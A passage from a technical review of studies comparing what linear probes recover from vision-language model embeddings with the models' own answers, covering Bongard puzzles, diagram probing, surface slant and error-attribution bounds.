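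As a control, Chandhok and colleagues shuffled the labels at random and retrained the probes. On LLaVA-NeXT's encoder, accuracy on dog breeds fell from 90.4% to 4.7%. This drop was almost guaranteed, because random labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new images. The control therefore can't show how much of the 90.4% comes from the structure of the embeddings and how much comes from training the probe on labels. In a second, more useful control, they gave the questions without images to Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5. It scored close to chance on every task except dog breeds, where it reached 11.6%, so the wording alone isn't enough to do well on these tasks.

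They also edited photographs to make the objects easier to recognize. Blurring everything except the main object raised the probe's score on LLaVA-NeXT's encoder from 77.5% to 87.8%. The score for the model's answers rose from 67.5% to 74.2%, a gain about two thirds as large.

### Comparisons without training labels

Some of a trained probe's accuracy may always come from what it learned from its labels. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) mostly avoids this problem by using fixed procedures to compute answers from the embeddings. In one task, the first image has a dot on an animal's leg, and the model must choose which of four dots on a different animal in the second image marks the same body part. The procedure, which needs no training labels, takes the embeddings of the patches under the dots and picks the option with the highest cosine similarity to the reference.

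They used similar procedures for four of the other five tasks. To match art styles, they compared statistics of the patch embeddings that capture texture but not its location. To find the odd one out among three or four images of objects, they picked the image whose embedding was least similar to the rest. Only depth estimation, where the task is to say which of two objects is closer to the camera, required training. They trained a decoder, considerably more powerful than a linear probe, to predict depth from the encoder's features.

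Fu and colleagues applied this to four encoders, each connected to the same language model, Vicuna. Two of them were CLIP and DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without any text. They also gave each full model a blank image in place of the real one:

| Task | DINOv2: embeddings | DINOv2: answers | CLIP: embeddings | CLIP: answers | CLIP: answers, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching object parts | 53.6% | 22.5% | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% |
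| Matching points of the same scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Matching parts by function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% |
| Depth order | 88.7% | 65.3% | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Art style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% |
| Odd object out | 59.8% | 31.5% | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% |

The embeddings did better than the full model in every comparison. With CLIP, the full model did about as well with a blank image as with the real one on four of the six tasks. It did worse with the real image when matching points of the same scene. The real image clearly helped only on art style.

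However, the procedures solve an easier version of the matching tasks, because they receive the positions of the dots and only have to compare the patches there. The model has to find the dots, read the letters next to them, connect each letter with the right part of the image and then compare those parts. Some of the gap could come from the first three steps. After fine-tuning, the language model attended more to the dots, which is consistent with this explanation.

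Another reason for caution about the numbers in the table is that only the projector in these models had been trained to handle images. Vicuna was frozen and had never learned to work with image vectors, so the failures are less surprising than they would be in a commercial model. But Fu and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen-VL, Phi-3-Vision and InternVL, whose developers had trained the encoder and the rest of the model together. Accuracy was again generally lower in the answers than in the embeddings.

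Next they looked for where the information disappears. They ran the same procedures on the image vectors inside the projector and in successive layers of the language model, and accuracy held up almost throughout. The main exception was the last layer, where DINOv2's scores on art style and matching by function fell sharply. This late drop can't explain the wrong answers, because the language model writes its reply from the last layer's vector at the final position in the sequence, and nothing later uses that layer's vectors at the image positions. Any visual information that affects the answer must already have moved to other positions by then.

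*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) more directly examines the visual information available to the language model. In self-attention, each position supplies a value vector, which other positions mix into their own embeddings. The researchers solved three tasks directly from the value vectors at image positions and compared the results with the model's answers question by question. On art style, the model's answers would have improved by 33.3% if it had fully used those vectors. Questions that the model answered correctly but the value vectors got wrong were rare on all three tasks, well below the rate that guessing would produce. The model therefore seems to have had no better source of visual information than these vectors.

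A better encoder didn't reliably produce a better full model either. Judged by its embeddings, DINOv2 was the best of the four encoders on five of Fu and colleagues' six tasks, but the model built on it was not the best on any of them. A researcher who chose an encoder by its probe scores would therefore have picked the wrong one for a model of this kind, while ranking the encoders by the models' answers would have underrated DINOv2.

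### Nodes and arrows

Most of these studies average an image's vectors or compare a few chosen patches. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) instead tested the vector at each position separately, in every layer of the encoder and the language model. Their images were computer-drawn diagrams of five labelled nodes connected by arrows. Their main model was Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B, and they asked about eleven properties, such as the colour of node A or the direction of the arrow between A and B.

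The model answered most of these questions well. It scored 95.5% on node colour, 78.4% on node shape and 85.7% on whether a line was solid or dashed. But it got the direction of an arrow right only 53.9% of the time, and whether a two-step path led from A to B 55.9% of the time. Both questions effectively have two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

The probes found different properties at different stages:

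- The colour and shape of a node, and the number of arrows entering or leaving it, became decodable in the vision encoder, mainly from patches near the node.
- The number of nodes with a given label and the total number of arrows also became decodable in the encoder, but from almost every patch in its later layers, including the empty background.
- Properties of a connection between two nodes, such as the colour or direction of an arrow, stayed close to chance in the encoder. For most of them, accuracy jumped at the words of the question that named the nodes.

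The last result makes sense because the encoder never receives the question, so nothing leads it to single out the relation between A and B and record it in one patch. Once the question names the two nodes, the language model can gather the relevant information in one place. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), citing Liao and colleagues, cautions that probes can overstate how much a model relies on the image unless researchers also test the model with the image removed. The risk is low here because the question about a given property was the same for every diagram, so the words alone could not reveal the answer.

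In pilot tests, Yoshida and colleagues also found that the probe for the colour of node A was 100% accurate on certain patches because it output the colour of whatever node the patch contained, whether or not that node was A. To prevent this, they doubled the training set by adding diagrams without the target, and required the probe to detect its absence. A question with two possible answers therefore had 400 training diagrams, 200 with the target and 200 without.

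The evidence for a gap on arrow direction is weaker than the paper's title implies. A probe counted as successful if it beat chance by any margin, and for two-step paths the margin was slight. Each layer's score also came from the position that did best on the test images, which inflates the score. With 200 test diagrams, guessing at 100 independent positions would typically produce a best score of about 59%. Even with this inflation, scores for the connection properties stayed near chance in the encoder, so single patches there probably contain very little information about them in linear form. The paper's appendix lists arrow direction and two-step paths among the properties that linear probes capture poorly.

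The results on flowcharts support the claim better. Qwen3-VL's answers about direction and paths scored 50.0%, while probes for every property tested exceeded chance in both the encoder and the language model. However, flowcharts have conventional layouts. If the software that draws them tends to place an arrow's starting node above its end node, a probe could predict the direction from the nodes' positions without detecting the arrowhead.

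For some properties, the model relies on the positions where the probe succeeds. Yoshida and colleagues replaced the vectors at those positions with an uninformative average and compared the effect with replacing the same number of random positions. In a late layer of the encoder, this lowered Qwen3-VL's accuracy on node shape by 55.7 percentage points more than replacing random positions did, and on arrow colour by 32.9 points more. The difference on arrow direction was 0.6 points, but accuracy there was already close to chance, so it could not fall much further.

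### The slant of a surface

All of these tasks have a short list of possible answers, but Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored, Not Graded*, asked for a number. Their images show two flat surfaces covered in polka dots and joined at an angle, like an open book. The only clue to the slant is the way the dots shrink and flatten. People typically judge the slant of such surfaces to be about 0.56 of the true angle, but their estimates vary with the actual slant.

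The slant that a person is supposed to judge isn't simply a property of the local texture. Zhang and colleagues controlled the optical slant, which corresponds directly to the texture gradient, and calculated the physical slant of the surface from it:

physical slant = optical slant − s × (field of view) / 4

Here s is +1 if the fold is convex and −1 if it is concave. With an optical slant of 40° and a field of view of 40°, the physical slant is 30° for a convex fold and 50° for a concave one. Estimating the physical slant therefore requires the model to use the shape of the whole scene.

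The models mostly failed to do this. In six families of open models, the answers clustered at a few round values, usually 0° and ±45°, almost regardless of the image, a pattern Zhang and colleagues call anchoring. Median errors exceeded 40°, and the models could not tell convex from concave folds. Neither rewording the question nor adding four labelled examples helped. When Zhang and colleagues probed the vision modules of four models, however, they found a strong correlation between the features and surface geometry. Slant was also linearly decodable from frozen features after the projector.

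The gap can shrink a lot when the model is trained on labels too. Before fine-tuning, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL had a mean error of 48.3°. Answering 0° every time would have given a slightly lower error, about 42.5°, if the test images covered the range of slants evenly. Zhang and colleagues then trained small adjustments to the model's attention layers on labelled images from a training set of 2,000. The mean error fell to 18.9° after 3 passes and 4.7° after 100. Accuracy at telling convex folds from concave ones rose from 50% to 96.8%, above the human average of 86%.

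Training reduced the anchoring but did not eliminate it. Before training, the model gave 3 different values for 400 test images, and it gave one of them 208 times. After training, it gave 171 values, which still clustered in places. A linear regression can output any number, while a language model has to write the number in digits, and some numbers are much more common in text than others. Part of the difference between the probe and the model's answers may therefore come from the answer format.

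### What the models answer instead

Wrong answers often reflect biases that have little to do with the image, such as the anchors at 0° and 45°. On BlindTest, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro counted five overlapping circles well, but when it miscounted more than five, it answered "5" 99.74% of the time. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues attribute this to the Olympic logo, which has five rings. Fu and colleagues found that a model's preferences among options A to D were much the same whether it had seen the real image or a blank one.

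These habits make it unlikely that the models are carefully comparing the relevant parts of the image and narrowly getting the comparison wrong. The models may still use some of the information in the embeddings, because a weak visual signal could shift the answer probabilities without overcoming the preference for a familiar answer.

The kind of training also seems to matter. Fu and colleagues added up to 10 trainable vectors to the start of the prompt, trained them on 1,000 examples of the task, and gained very little. Vompa and colleagues had much more success with 100 vectors on Bongard puzzles, but with different models and tasks. Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned the encoder, the projector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples, with the same number of trainable parameters each time. Fine-tuning the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks, which is more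 direct evidence of a problem in the language model than the gap alone.

### Where the answers beat the probe

The order reverses for spatial relations. In Chandhok and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-1.5 with a 13-billion-parameter language model correctly identified whether one object was left of, right of, above or below another 74.0% of the time. The probe on its encoder scored 50.5%, even when trained on 13,500 labelled images.

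Chandhok and colleagues can't be quite right in concluding that the encoder loses information about arrangement and that the language model makes up for some of the loss. A language model can't recover the position of a dog in a synthetic scene if the image vectors don't contain it, and Vicuna scored only 25.6% without the image. The vectors must therefore have contained enough information to support a score of 74.0%. The probe could easily have missed that information, because pooling discards the order of the vectors.

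The reversal doesn't occur in every model. LLaVA-NeXT's answers about spatial relations scored 37.6%, below the probe's 49.8%, and InstructBLIP's were close to chance. Chandhok and colleagues point to the fine-tuning data. About 35% of LLaVA-1.5's data concerns spatial arrangement, compared with about 26% of LLaVA-NeXT's. That difference seems too small to explain the whole gap between the two models.

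Language models can also make up for poorly processed image vectors. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) studied three models with CLIP encoders, selectively disabling self-attention so that the image vectors contained less information about their surroundings. The vectors from the intact encoder already contained meaning that the language model could use directly. When the vectors were weakened, the language model could largely do the missing processing itself and recover its performance.

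Results on BlindTest give a similar hint. The 0.5-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-OneVision have identical vision encoders, but the larger one is much better at naming a letter that has a red circle around it. This comparison shows, without a probe, that a low score for the smaller model on this task can't be due to information missing from its encoder.

These results are consistent with the gaps elsewhere if a language model's use of image vectors depends on the task it has learned. LLaVA-1.5 saw many questions about left and right during fine-tuning but hardly any about dog breeds. The table below sorts the main results by where the probe or fixed procedure found the information. All encoder scores come from frozen embeddings.

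| Where the information was found | Task and model | Encoder | Written answers | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the encoder, with much worse answers | Line crossings, Phi-3.5-vision | 99.5% | 33.1% | Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues |
| In the encoder, with much worse answers | Dog breeds, LLaVA-1.5 7B | 91.9% | 19.9% | Chandhok and colleagues |
| In the encoder, with much worse answers | Matching points of a scene, DINOv2 with Vicuna | 81.9% | 17.0% | Fu and colleagues |
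| In the encoder, with much worse answers | Surface slant, Qwen2.5-VL 3B | strong correlation | mean error of 48.3° | Zhang and colleagues |
| In the encoder, then lost in the language model's last layer | Matching parts by function, DINOv2 with Vicuna | 41.1% | 15.5% | Fu and colleagues |
| Barely found in the encoder | Arrow direction in synthetic diagrams, Qwen3-VL 8B | near chance | 53.9% | Yoshida and colleagues |
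| Missed by the probe, but evident from the answers | Spatial relations, LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.5% | 74.0% | Chandhok and colleagues |

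## What a gap between probe and answer implies

When a probe on a model's embeddings beats the model's own answers, the obvious explanation is that the model sees well and reasons badly. Vompa and colleagues explain the Bongard results in this way, blaming the language model's handling of the image vectors and clearing the vision encoder. The argument runs as follows:

1. The probe sorts new images correctly, so the distinction is recoverable from the embeddings.
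2. The language model receives those embeddings.
3. The model has the same task as the probe and understands it.
4. The language model can process the embeddings in non-linear ways, so it should do at least as well as a linear classifier.
5. The failure therefore lies after the encoder.

### What reaches the language model

A probe can sort images correctly without detecting the rule. One concept in Bongard-OpenWorld is people playing water polo in a swimming pool. If most of the negatives showed sports on dry land, a probe could classify most queries using embeddings that recorded only the blue water. Its score would then be weak evidence that the encoder represents water polo. The argument that the failure lies after the encoder would still hold, because the language model also receives the information about the blue water and could have used it to answer correctly.

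The projector is a more direct reason to doubt that the language model causes the gap. The LSC is computed from vectors that have not yet passed through the projector, which could destroy the distinction. On BlindTest, however, probes did as well after the projector as before it. On Bongard-OpenWorld, Vompa and colleagues raised Phi's accuracy to 94.2% without changing the encoder or the projector, so the projected vectors must contain enough information for that score.

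### Whether the model has the same task

Unlike the centroid probe, the model can misinterpret instructions. In their prompt, Vompa and colleagues put the photographs that follow the rule first but label them "cat_2", and put the others second but label them "cat_1". A model could compare the photographs correctly and still lose points by mixing up the labels.

Phi's score of 59.0% comes from a prompt that mixes text and photographs. With all the instructions first and the photographs at the end, Phi scored 79.4%, using the same weights and vision embeddings. This change of layout removes most of the 25-point gap between Phi's original score and the LSC of 84.0%, and the 95% intervals around 79.4% and 84.0% overlap. The order of the photographs can matter even more. Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 92.2% with the query after the examples and 54.8% with the query before them.

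On Bongard-HOI, the prompt explains much less of the gap. Phi's best score without additional training was 59.9%, with a prompt that told it to reason in writing before answering, while the LSC was 71.9%.

The number of photographs could be the problem instead. Vompa and colleagues turned Bongard-HOI into four-option multiple-choice questions about single photographs, and Phi answered 78.9% correctly. A simple procedure that used only CLIP's image and text embeddings chose the right option 78.8% of the time. Phi therefore recognises most of these interactions in single photographs, and its difficulties begin when it has to compare several. The result doesn't show whether thirteen images are too many for Phi or whether it has trouble inferring a rule from any number of them. Repeating the puzzles with two or three examples per group would help separate these explanations. The failure would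 come after the encoder in either case, but only trouble inferring a rule would be a failure of reasoning in the usual sense.

Answer bias could also explain the gap. Suppose a model's preference for "cat_2" over "cat_1", measured in log-odds, averages 3 for positive queries and 1 for negative ones, with little variation. Both numbers are above 0, so the model answers "cat_2" every time and scores 50%. Subtracting 2 from every preference would make nearly all the answers correct, because the model compares the photographs well but has its threshold in the wrong place.

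The AUC (the area under the ROC curve) would reveal this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive query gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. Guessing gives 0.5, and the biased model in the example would get nearly 1. Computing the AUC from the probabilities Phi assigns to the two labels would show how much of its gap is due to bias.

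### What the model could compute and what it learned to compute

The premise that a non-linear reader should do at least as well as a linear one combines a claim about capacity with a prediction about behaviour.

The claim about capacity is plausible. Self-attention computes weighted averages of vectors, and equal weights on six photographs would produce roughly their centroid. It also computes dot products between vectors, which is how the probe compares the query with each centroid. A language model with suitable parameters could therefore come close to reproducing the probe's computation.

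The prediction doesn't follow, because training only finds weights that reduce the loss on the training data. A network large enough to multiply six-digit numbers will do it badly if nothing in its training rewarded multiplication. Similarly, Phi would have learned a good procedure for Bongard puzzles only if that procedure had also helped it predict its training text. LLaVA-1.5's trouble with dog breeds may have the same cause, since its fine-tuning data included few breeds.

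The argument does not depend on the prediction. If the vectors contain enough information for 84% accuracy and a language model of this kind could extract it, then accuracy is only 59% because of what happens to the vectors after the encoder. Calling this a failure of the language model is still partly a choice of description, because the encoder may supply the information in a form that suits an averaging probe but not this particular language model, such as a faint signal spread over hundreds of positions. An encoder that presented the same information differently might close the gap with no change to the language model.

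### Training Phi to answer

If the information is in the vectors, training the rest of the model should teach it to use that information in its answers. Vompa and colleagues tried such training in two main ways, using 500 puzzles from Bongard-OpenWorld and 4,000 from Bongard-HOI.

The first method, postfix tuning, trains only the 100 vectors added after the photographs and leaves the model's weights frozen. In these language models, each position can draw only on earlier positions, so the trained vectors can't change the vectors at the image positions in any layer. They can only change how the model uses those image vectors. The accuracy of a centroid probe on Phi's final embeddings should therefore, in principle, have stayed the same. It rose from 76.4% to 77.4%, a change small enough to come from differences between runs.

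The second method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), makes small changes to the weights themselves. For a weight matrix W, it trains two thin matrices, B and A, and uses W + BA in place of W. If W were 3,000 × 3,000, it would contain 9 million weights. The researchers chose a rank of 8, so B would be 3,000 × 8 and A would be 8 × 3,000, for a total of 48,000 weights.

These are the written-answer scores with the prompt layout used in training, next to the LSC, which differs by a few tenths of a point between runs:

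| Model and dataset | Untrained | Postfix tuning | LoRA | LSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-vision, OpenWorld | 59.0% | 94.2% | 89.8% | 84.0% |
| Phi-3.5-vision, HOI | 52.1% | 63.2% | 78.6% | 71.9% |
| Pixtral 12B, OpenWorld | 72.4% | 93.6% | 93.4% | 76.0% |
| Pixtral 12B, HOI | 57.8% | 66.4% | 78.0% | 62.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B, OpenWorld | 76.0% | 86.0% | 92.4% | 89.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B, HOI | 56.5% | 56.1% | 84.2% | 74.1% |

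With LoRA, the answers were more accurate than the probe in all six rows, and the 95% intervals are clearly separate in all but two, Phi and Gemma on OpenWorld. Postfix tuning worked well on OpenWorld but much less well on HOI, where it had no effect on Gemma.

LoRA on the language model alone performed about as well as LoRA on the language model and the vision encoder together. In twelve comparisons, the two versions never differed by more than 0.9 points, well within the margin of error. This supports the view that the encoder isn't what limits the answers, but failing to improve the encoder with LoRA doesn't prove that a better encoder wouldn't help. For Gemma, the two versions scored the same in all four comparisons and its LSC didn't change either, so the adjustments to its encoder may have had almost no effect.

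Vompa and colleagues attribute the scores above the LSC to a non-linear decision boundary that the probe can't produce. But the comparison is uneven, because training used hundreds or thousands of labelled puzzles and the probe had only twelve labelled photographs. A fairer test would use the same training puzzles to learn which directions in the embedding matter, and run the centroid probe on embeddings reweighted to match. If the probe's score rose to 94%, the non-linear explanation would be unnecessary.

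A successful repair also doesn't show where the fault was. Vompa and colleagues raised Phi's OpenWorld score from 59.0% to 90.2% by training only its projector, leaving the language model's weights unchanged. If the fault were in whichever part responds to training, it would now be in the projector. The repair was fragile. On the other prompt layout, Phi scored 73.8% after this training, down from 79.4% before it. Postfix tuning transferred better, with a score of 90.2% on the layout not used in training.

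### Awakened or taught

Vompa and colleagues interpret the success of postfix tuning as evidence that the model already had "dormant reasoning pathways." On HOI, where postfix tuning fell well short of LoRA, they conclude that the model's weights have to change.

The OpenWorld result shows that Phi's original weights can solve 94.2% of the puzzles when the right trained vectors follow the photographs, since every step from photographs to answer runs on those weights. Whether Phi had a dormant ability depends on what the vectors contribute. They might only clarify the task, correct a bias towards one label and enforce the answer format. But the 100 vectors contain hundreds of thousands of adjustable numbers, and no typed prompt could produce most of their possible values. They also give the model 100 extra positions in which to collect and compare information from the photographs. The vectors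 therefore have ample capacity to introduce a new procedure, even if it has to be assembled from operations the model already performs.

At least some of the gain is of the modest kind. A different prompt layout, without any training, provides 20 of the 35 points that Phi gained on OpenWorld. The trained vectors are needed to explain only the other 15 or so.

The failure of postfix tuning on HOI isn't good evidence that the model lacks the ability, because training may miss vectors that would work. The method reportedly worked best with an unusually high learning rate and very small batches, so failure with one configuration doesn't rule out success with another.

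After training, the models also succeed on new concepts, so memorised concepts can't explain their results. None of the concepts in the OpenWorld test puzzles appear in the training puzzles. On HOI, after LoRA, Phi scored 79.5% when both the object and the action were familiar from training and 80.0% when both were new. The skill also carries over between datasets. After LoRA training on HOI alone, Gemma 3 4B's OpenWorld score rose from 68.6% to 87.2%.

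This reply rules out memorisation, but success on new concepts fits both remaining explanations. A model that can compare a query with two groups of photographs would do so for new concepts whether it had just learned the procedure or already had it. Success on new concepts is better evidence about the embeddings than about which explanation is right. *Beyond Decodability* found that vision models trained from scratch often have features that a linear probe can decode but that lack the linear structure needed to generalise to new combinations of concepts. In those experiments, this structure appeared only when the training data were very diverse. If the same is true of CLIP-style encoders, the trained model's success on unfamiliar combinations may be due in large part to the millions of captioned photographs used to train the encoder.

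LoRA also reduced some of Phi's existing abilities. After training on Bongard-HOI, Phi's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about single photographs from the same dataset fell from 78.9% to 67.6%. It would be odd for Phi to become worse at recognising the interactions it was trained on if training had only activated an existing skill. Postfix tuning causes no lasting loss of this kind, because deleting the trained vectors restores the original model.

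### Adding a loss for separability

Training on answers alone doesn't require the final embeddings to be linearly separable. Vompa and colleagues therefore tried adding a second term to the training loss:

L = wₙ × L_NT + w_c × L_sim

L_NT is the usual next-token loss, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to the correct answer. L_sim is a contrastive loss, which is low when the query's final embedding is closer to its own group's centroid than to the other group's. The weights wₙ and w_c set the balance between the two losses.

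The contrastive term belongs to a family called InfoNCE. With two centroids, the standard form of this loss is

L_sim = −log [ e^(cos(q, c)/τ) / (e^(cos(q, c)/τ) + e^(cos(q, c′)/τ)) ]

where q is the query's embedding, c is the correct centroid, c′ is the wrong one, and τ is a fixed number that controls how sharply the loss responds to differences. With τ = 0.1 and similarities of 0.8 to the correct centroid and 0.7 to the wrong one, the loss is about 0.31. If the similarities are swapped, it is about 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the two similarities, which is also what the centroid probe uses to classify the query. In effect, the added term trains the model to make that probe succeed on its final embeddings.

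With LoRA, the probe's accuracy on Phi's final embeddings was 93.8% on OpenWorld and 82.0% on HOI, up from 74.8% and 63.6% with training on answers alone. The accuracy of the written answers improved much less. On OpenWorld, it rose from 92.4% to 95.6% for Gemma 3 4B and from 93.4% to 95.0% for Pixtral. On HOI, it rose by 0.6 points for Phi and 1.6 points for Pixtral, and did not improve for Gemma.

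A small effect on the answers is to be expected, because nothing later in the model uses the last layer's vectors at the image positions. Separating those vectors can help the answers only indirectly, by changing earlier layers. In a sweep of the contrastive term's weight for Phi on HOI, the highest setting on one schedule gave the best probe accuracy, 83.6%, and the worst answer accuracy, 68.9%. Each setting had only one training run, but a drop of that size is unlikely to be noise.

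On HOI, the added contrastive loss also made Pixtral and Gemma more dependent on the layout of the prompt, which created a new gap between probe and answer. Pixtral scored 79.6% on the layout used in training but 62.0% on the other one, even though the probe on its final embeddings still scored 77.6%. Without the contrastive loss, its score fell only from 78.0% to 74.4%. On the other layout, Gemma scored 67.4% with the loss and 81.8% without it. Phi's score fell about six points with or without the loss, and on OpenWorld the loss did not have this effect on Pixtral or Gemma.

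Phi's performance on other kinds of questions suffered as well. These are its scores after LoRA training on Bongard-HOI:

| Question set | Untrained | Trained on answers | With contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single HOI photographs | 78.9% | 67.6% | 54.5% |
| POPE (which objects are present) | 79.7% | 71.3% | 68.4% |
| A-OKVQA (world knowledge) | 74.3% | 64.7% | 55.7% |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 87.4% | 79.7% | 73.8% |

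The contrastive loss helped on part of Winoground, the benchmark of captions with reordered words. Pixtral's score for matching captions to images was 28.8% before training, 43.5% after training on HOI answers and 54.8% with the contrastive term. But its score for matching images to captions rose from 4.3% to 24.8% after training on answers, and was only 12.3% with the contrastive term.

### From the size of a gap to the causes of errors

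A difference between two accuracies doesn't show what went wrong on any particular question. With the worse prompt layout, Phi got 205 of the 500 OpenWorld puzzles wrong, and the probe got 80 wrong. So at least 125 of Phi's errors (61%), and possibly all 205, were on puzzles the probe got right. With the better layout, Phi made 103 errors, so the minimum falls to 23 (22% of them).

Even on those puzzles, the probe may have been right by chance. If the embeddings contained real evidence for only 68% of the puzzles, and the probe got half of the rest right by chance, it would also score 84%. Researchers have to examine the model's errors one by one, and allow for mistakes by the probe, to find out how many occur despite good visual evidence.

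*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's errors on simple questions, such as "What is the color of the traffic light?", into two kinds. In a visual-representation failure, the model's internal vectors lack the evidence needed for the correct answer. In a visual-utilization failure, the vectors contain the evidence but the model doesn't use it successfully. If a model calls a red traffic light green, for instance, its vectors may not encode the red, or they may encode it but the model still answers "green" because it associates traffic lights with that color.

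The test of LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used about 6,000 photographs of everyday scenes in which people had annotated the colour, material and shape of objects. Each question listed 11 colours, 15 materials or 5 shapes as the possible answers.

Their probe, VELens, looks for evidence in the vectors at the image positions inside the language model. To test for red in a traffic light, it works like this:

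1. Take the vectors at the image positions inside the box that an annotator drew around the traffic light, in every layer.
2. Multiply each vector by the matrix that the model normally uses to choose its next word. This technique, called the logit lens, gives every token in the vocabulary a score and therefore a rank.
3. Calculate the share of tokens for other colours that rank below "red". Each colour has four spellings, with and without a capital letter and a leading space, so "red" has 40 rival tokens. If its best-ranked spelling beats 30 of them, the score at that position is 0.75.
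4. Average the scores over the box, which gives one number per layer.
5. Feed these numbers into a logistic regression, trained on the human annotations, which decides whether there is evidence of red.

A second probe checks for evidence of the object itself, and an error counts as a utilization failure only if both probes succeed. The image comes before the question in the prompt, so the image vectors can't contain information about the question. The best combination of probes distinguished present attributes from absent ones with an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

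On this measure, 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's were utilization failures.

VELens uses vectors that have already passed through the projector and into the language model, whereas the LSC uses vectors straight from the encoder. A representation failure found with VELens could therefore come from the encoder, the projector or the language model's processing of the image.

### Bounds for an imperfect probe

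VELens can miss evidence that is present or report evidence that is absent, so Veikherman and colleagues also calculated bounds on the true share of utilization failures. They made two altered versions of each photograph, one with noise added to the object to weaken the evidence and one with everything else blurred to strengthen it. Neither change should affect the correct answer.

Let μ be the true share of errors in which the evidence is present. The probe's misses come from both kinds of error:

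miss rate = μ × (miss rate when evidence is present) + (1 − μ) × (miss rate when evidence is absent)

The first term can't be negative, so the miss rate is at least as large as the second term. Dividing by the miss rate when evidence is absent gives

1 − μ ≤ (miss rate) / (miss rate when evidence is absent)

Nobody can observe the miss rate when evidence is absent, because nobody knows which errors those are. The authors replace it with the miss rate on the degraded photographs, assuming that the true value is at least as high. The lower bound is then

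μ ≥ 1 − (miss rate on originals) / (miss rate on degraded photographs)

Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors. The probe finds no evidence in 200 (20%) of the original photographs, but it finds none in 80% after the researchers blur the objects. If the probe also finds none in at least 80% of the errors where there is no evidence to find, there can be at most 200/0.80 = 250 such errors. At least 750 of the 1,000 errors must then be utilization failures, which gives the bound of 1 − 0.20/0.80 = 0.75.

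Similarly, the upper bound is the detection rate on the originals divided by the detection rate on the photographs that emphasize the object. If those rates were 80% and 90%, at most 89% of the errors would be utilization failures.

On the real data, the lower bounds are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. The upper bounds rule out less, because emphasizing the object barely changed the probe's results. In one series of tests on LLaVA's errors, the detection rate rose only from 86.5% to 88.8%.

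### How safe the lower bound is

The lower bound depends on the assumption that the probe fails to detect evidence at least as often when the evidence is absent as when the photograph is noisy. The published figures imply that, after noise was added, the probe failed to detect evidence in about 69% of LLaVA's errors and 77% of Qwen's. The bound therefore assumes that when evidence is absent, VELens wrongly reports it in at most about 31% of LLaVA's errors and 23% of Qwen's.

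Veikherman and colleagues argue that this is conservative, since adding noise removes evidence only indirectly and imperfectly. They chose a moderate level of noise, at which a person can still recognise the object. Heavier noise would make the probe miss more and raise the bound. At 90% noise, the detection rate on LLaVA's errors fell to 10.4%, which would put the bound at about 85%.

But noise can also remove misleading cues present in the original photograph. If a banana is in deep shadow, for example, the encoder may fail to register its colour. The language model may still recognise the banana, and its vectors at those positions may rank "yellow" highly because bananas are usually yellow. VELens would then report evidence of yellow that didn't come from the visible colour. Noise over the banana would hide its shape as well, and the false report would disappear. In cases like this, the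 probe makes more false reports on the original photographs than on the noisy ones, so the lower bound is too high.

The AUC isn't enough to determine the bounds, because it measures the probe's performance on the whole test set. The bounds depend on how the probe performs on the examples the model gets wrong, which probably include a larger share of small, dark or ambiguous objects.

The conclusion that most errors are utilization failures would hold for LLaVA even if the probe often reported evidence that was absent. For Qwen, it allows fewer false reports. The probe missed 15.6% of LLaVA's errors. For at least half of LLaVA's errors to be utilization failures, the probe must miss at least 31% of the cases where evidence is absent, so it can falsely report evidence in up to 69% of those cases. The probe missed 30.0% of Qwen's errors, so it must miss at least 60% of such cases and can falsely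 report evidence in at most 40%.

The bounds don't address a separate problem with the labels. To simplify the options, the researchers merged the original annotations into broader categories. "Off white" and "silver" became gray, "cylindrical" became curved, and "octagonal" became triangular. A model that calls an off-white wall white is therefore wrong by these labels. The probe was trained on the same labels, so it may well predict gray, and the case then counts as a failure to use visual information even though the model described the wall accurately. LLaVA got 39.2% of the questions wrong, a high rate for multiple-choice questions about colour, material and shape, and some of those errors may come from the labels.

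Increasing the model's attention to the object corrected 25.2% of the errors where VELens had found evidence and 12% of the others, which is some evidence that the two categories reflect a real difference. But the estimates apply only to the colour, material and shape of a single object. Veikherman and colleagues say that relations between objects would require a different kind of probe, because finding a cat and a dog doesn't establish which is on the left. A Bongard puzzle requires comparing thirteen photographs, so the 84.4% figure can't be applied to Phi's errors on those puzzles.

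## Whether a successful probe reveals structure

The comparison between a probe and a model's answers depends on what the probe's score shows about the embeddings. Researchers draw conclusions of quite different strength from a successful probe:

- The distinction is decodable. Some classifier can recover it from the embeddings of new images.
- The distinction organises the embedding space. Images on the same side of it are generally close together, and it accounts for much of the variation between embeddings.
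- The model represents the distinction. It has an internal state that stands for, say, riding a horse, and it processes the image accordingly, even when the state is wrong.

A probe can decode a distinction that has almost no effect on how the embeddings are arranged. Suppose each photograph's embedding has two numbers. The first is brightness, spread evenly between −10 and 10. The second is 0.1 if someone in the photograph is riding a horse and −0.1 otherwise. A trained probe can classify every photograph correctly using only the second number, yet riding accounts for only 0.03% of the variance (0.01 out of about 33.3). The distance between two embeddings depends almost entirely on the difference in brightness.

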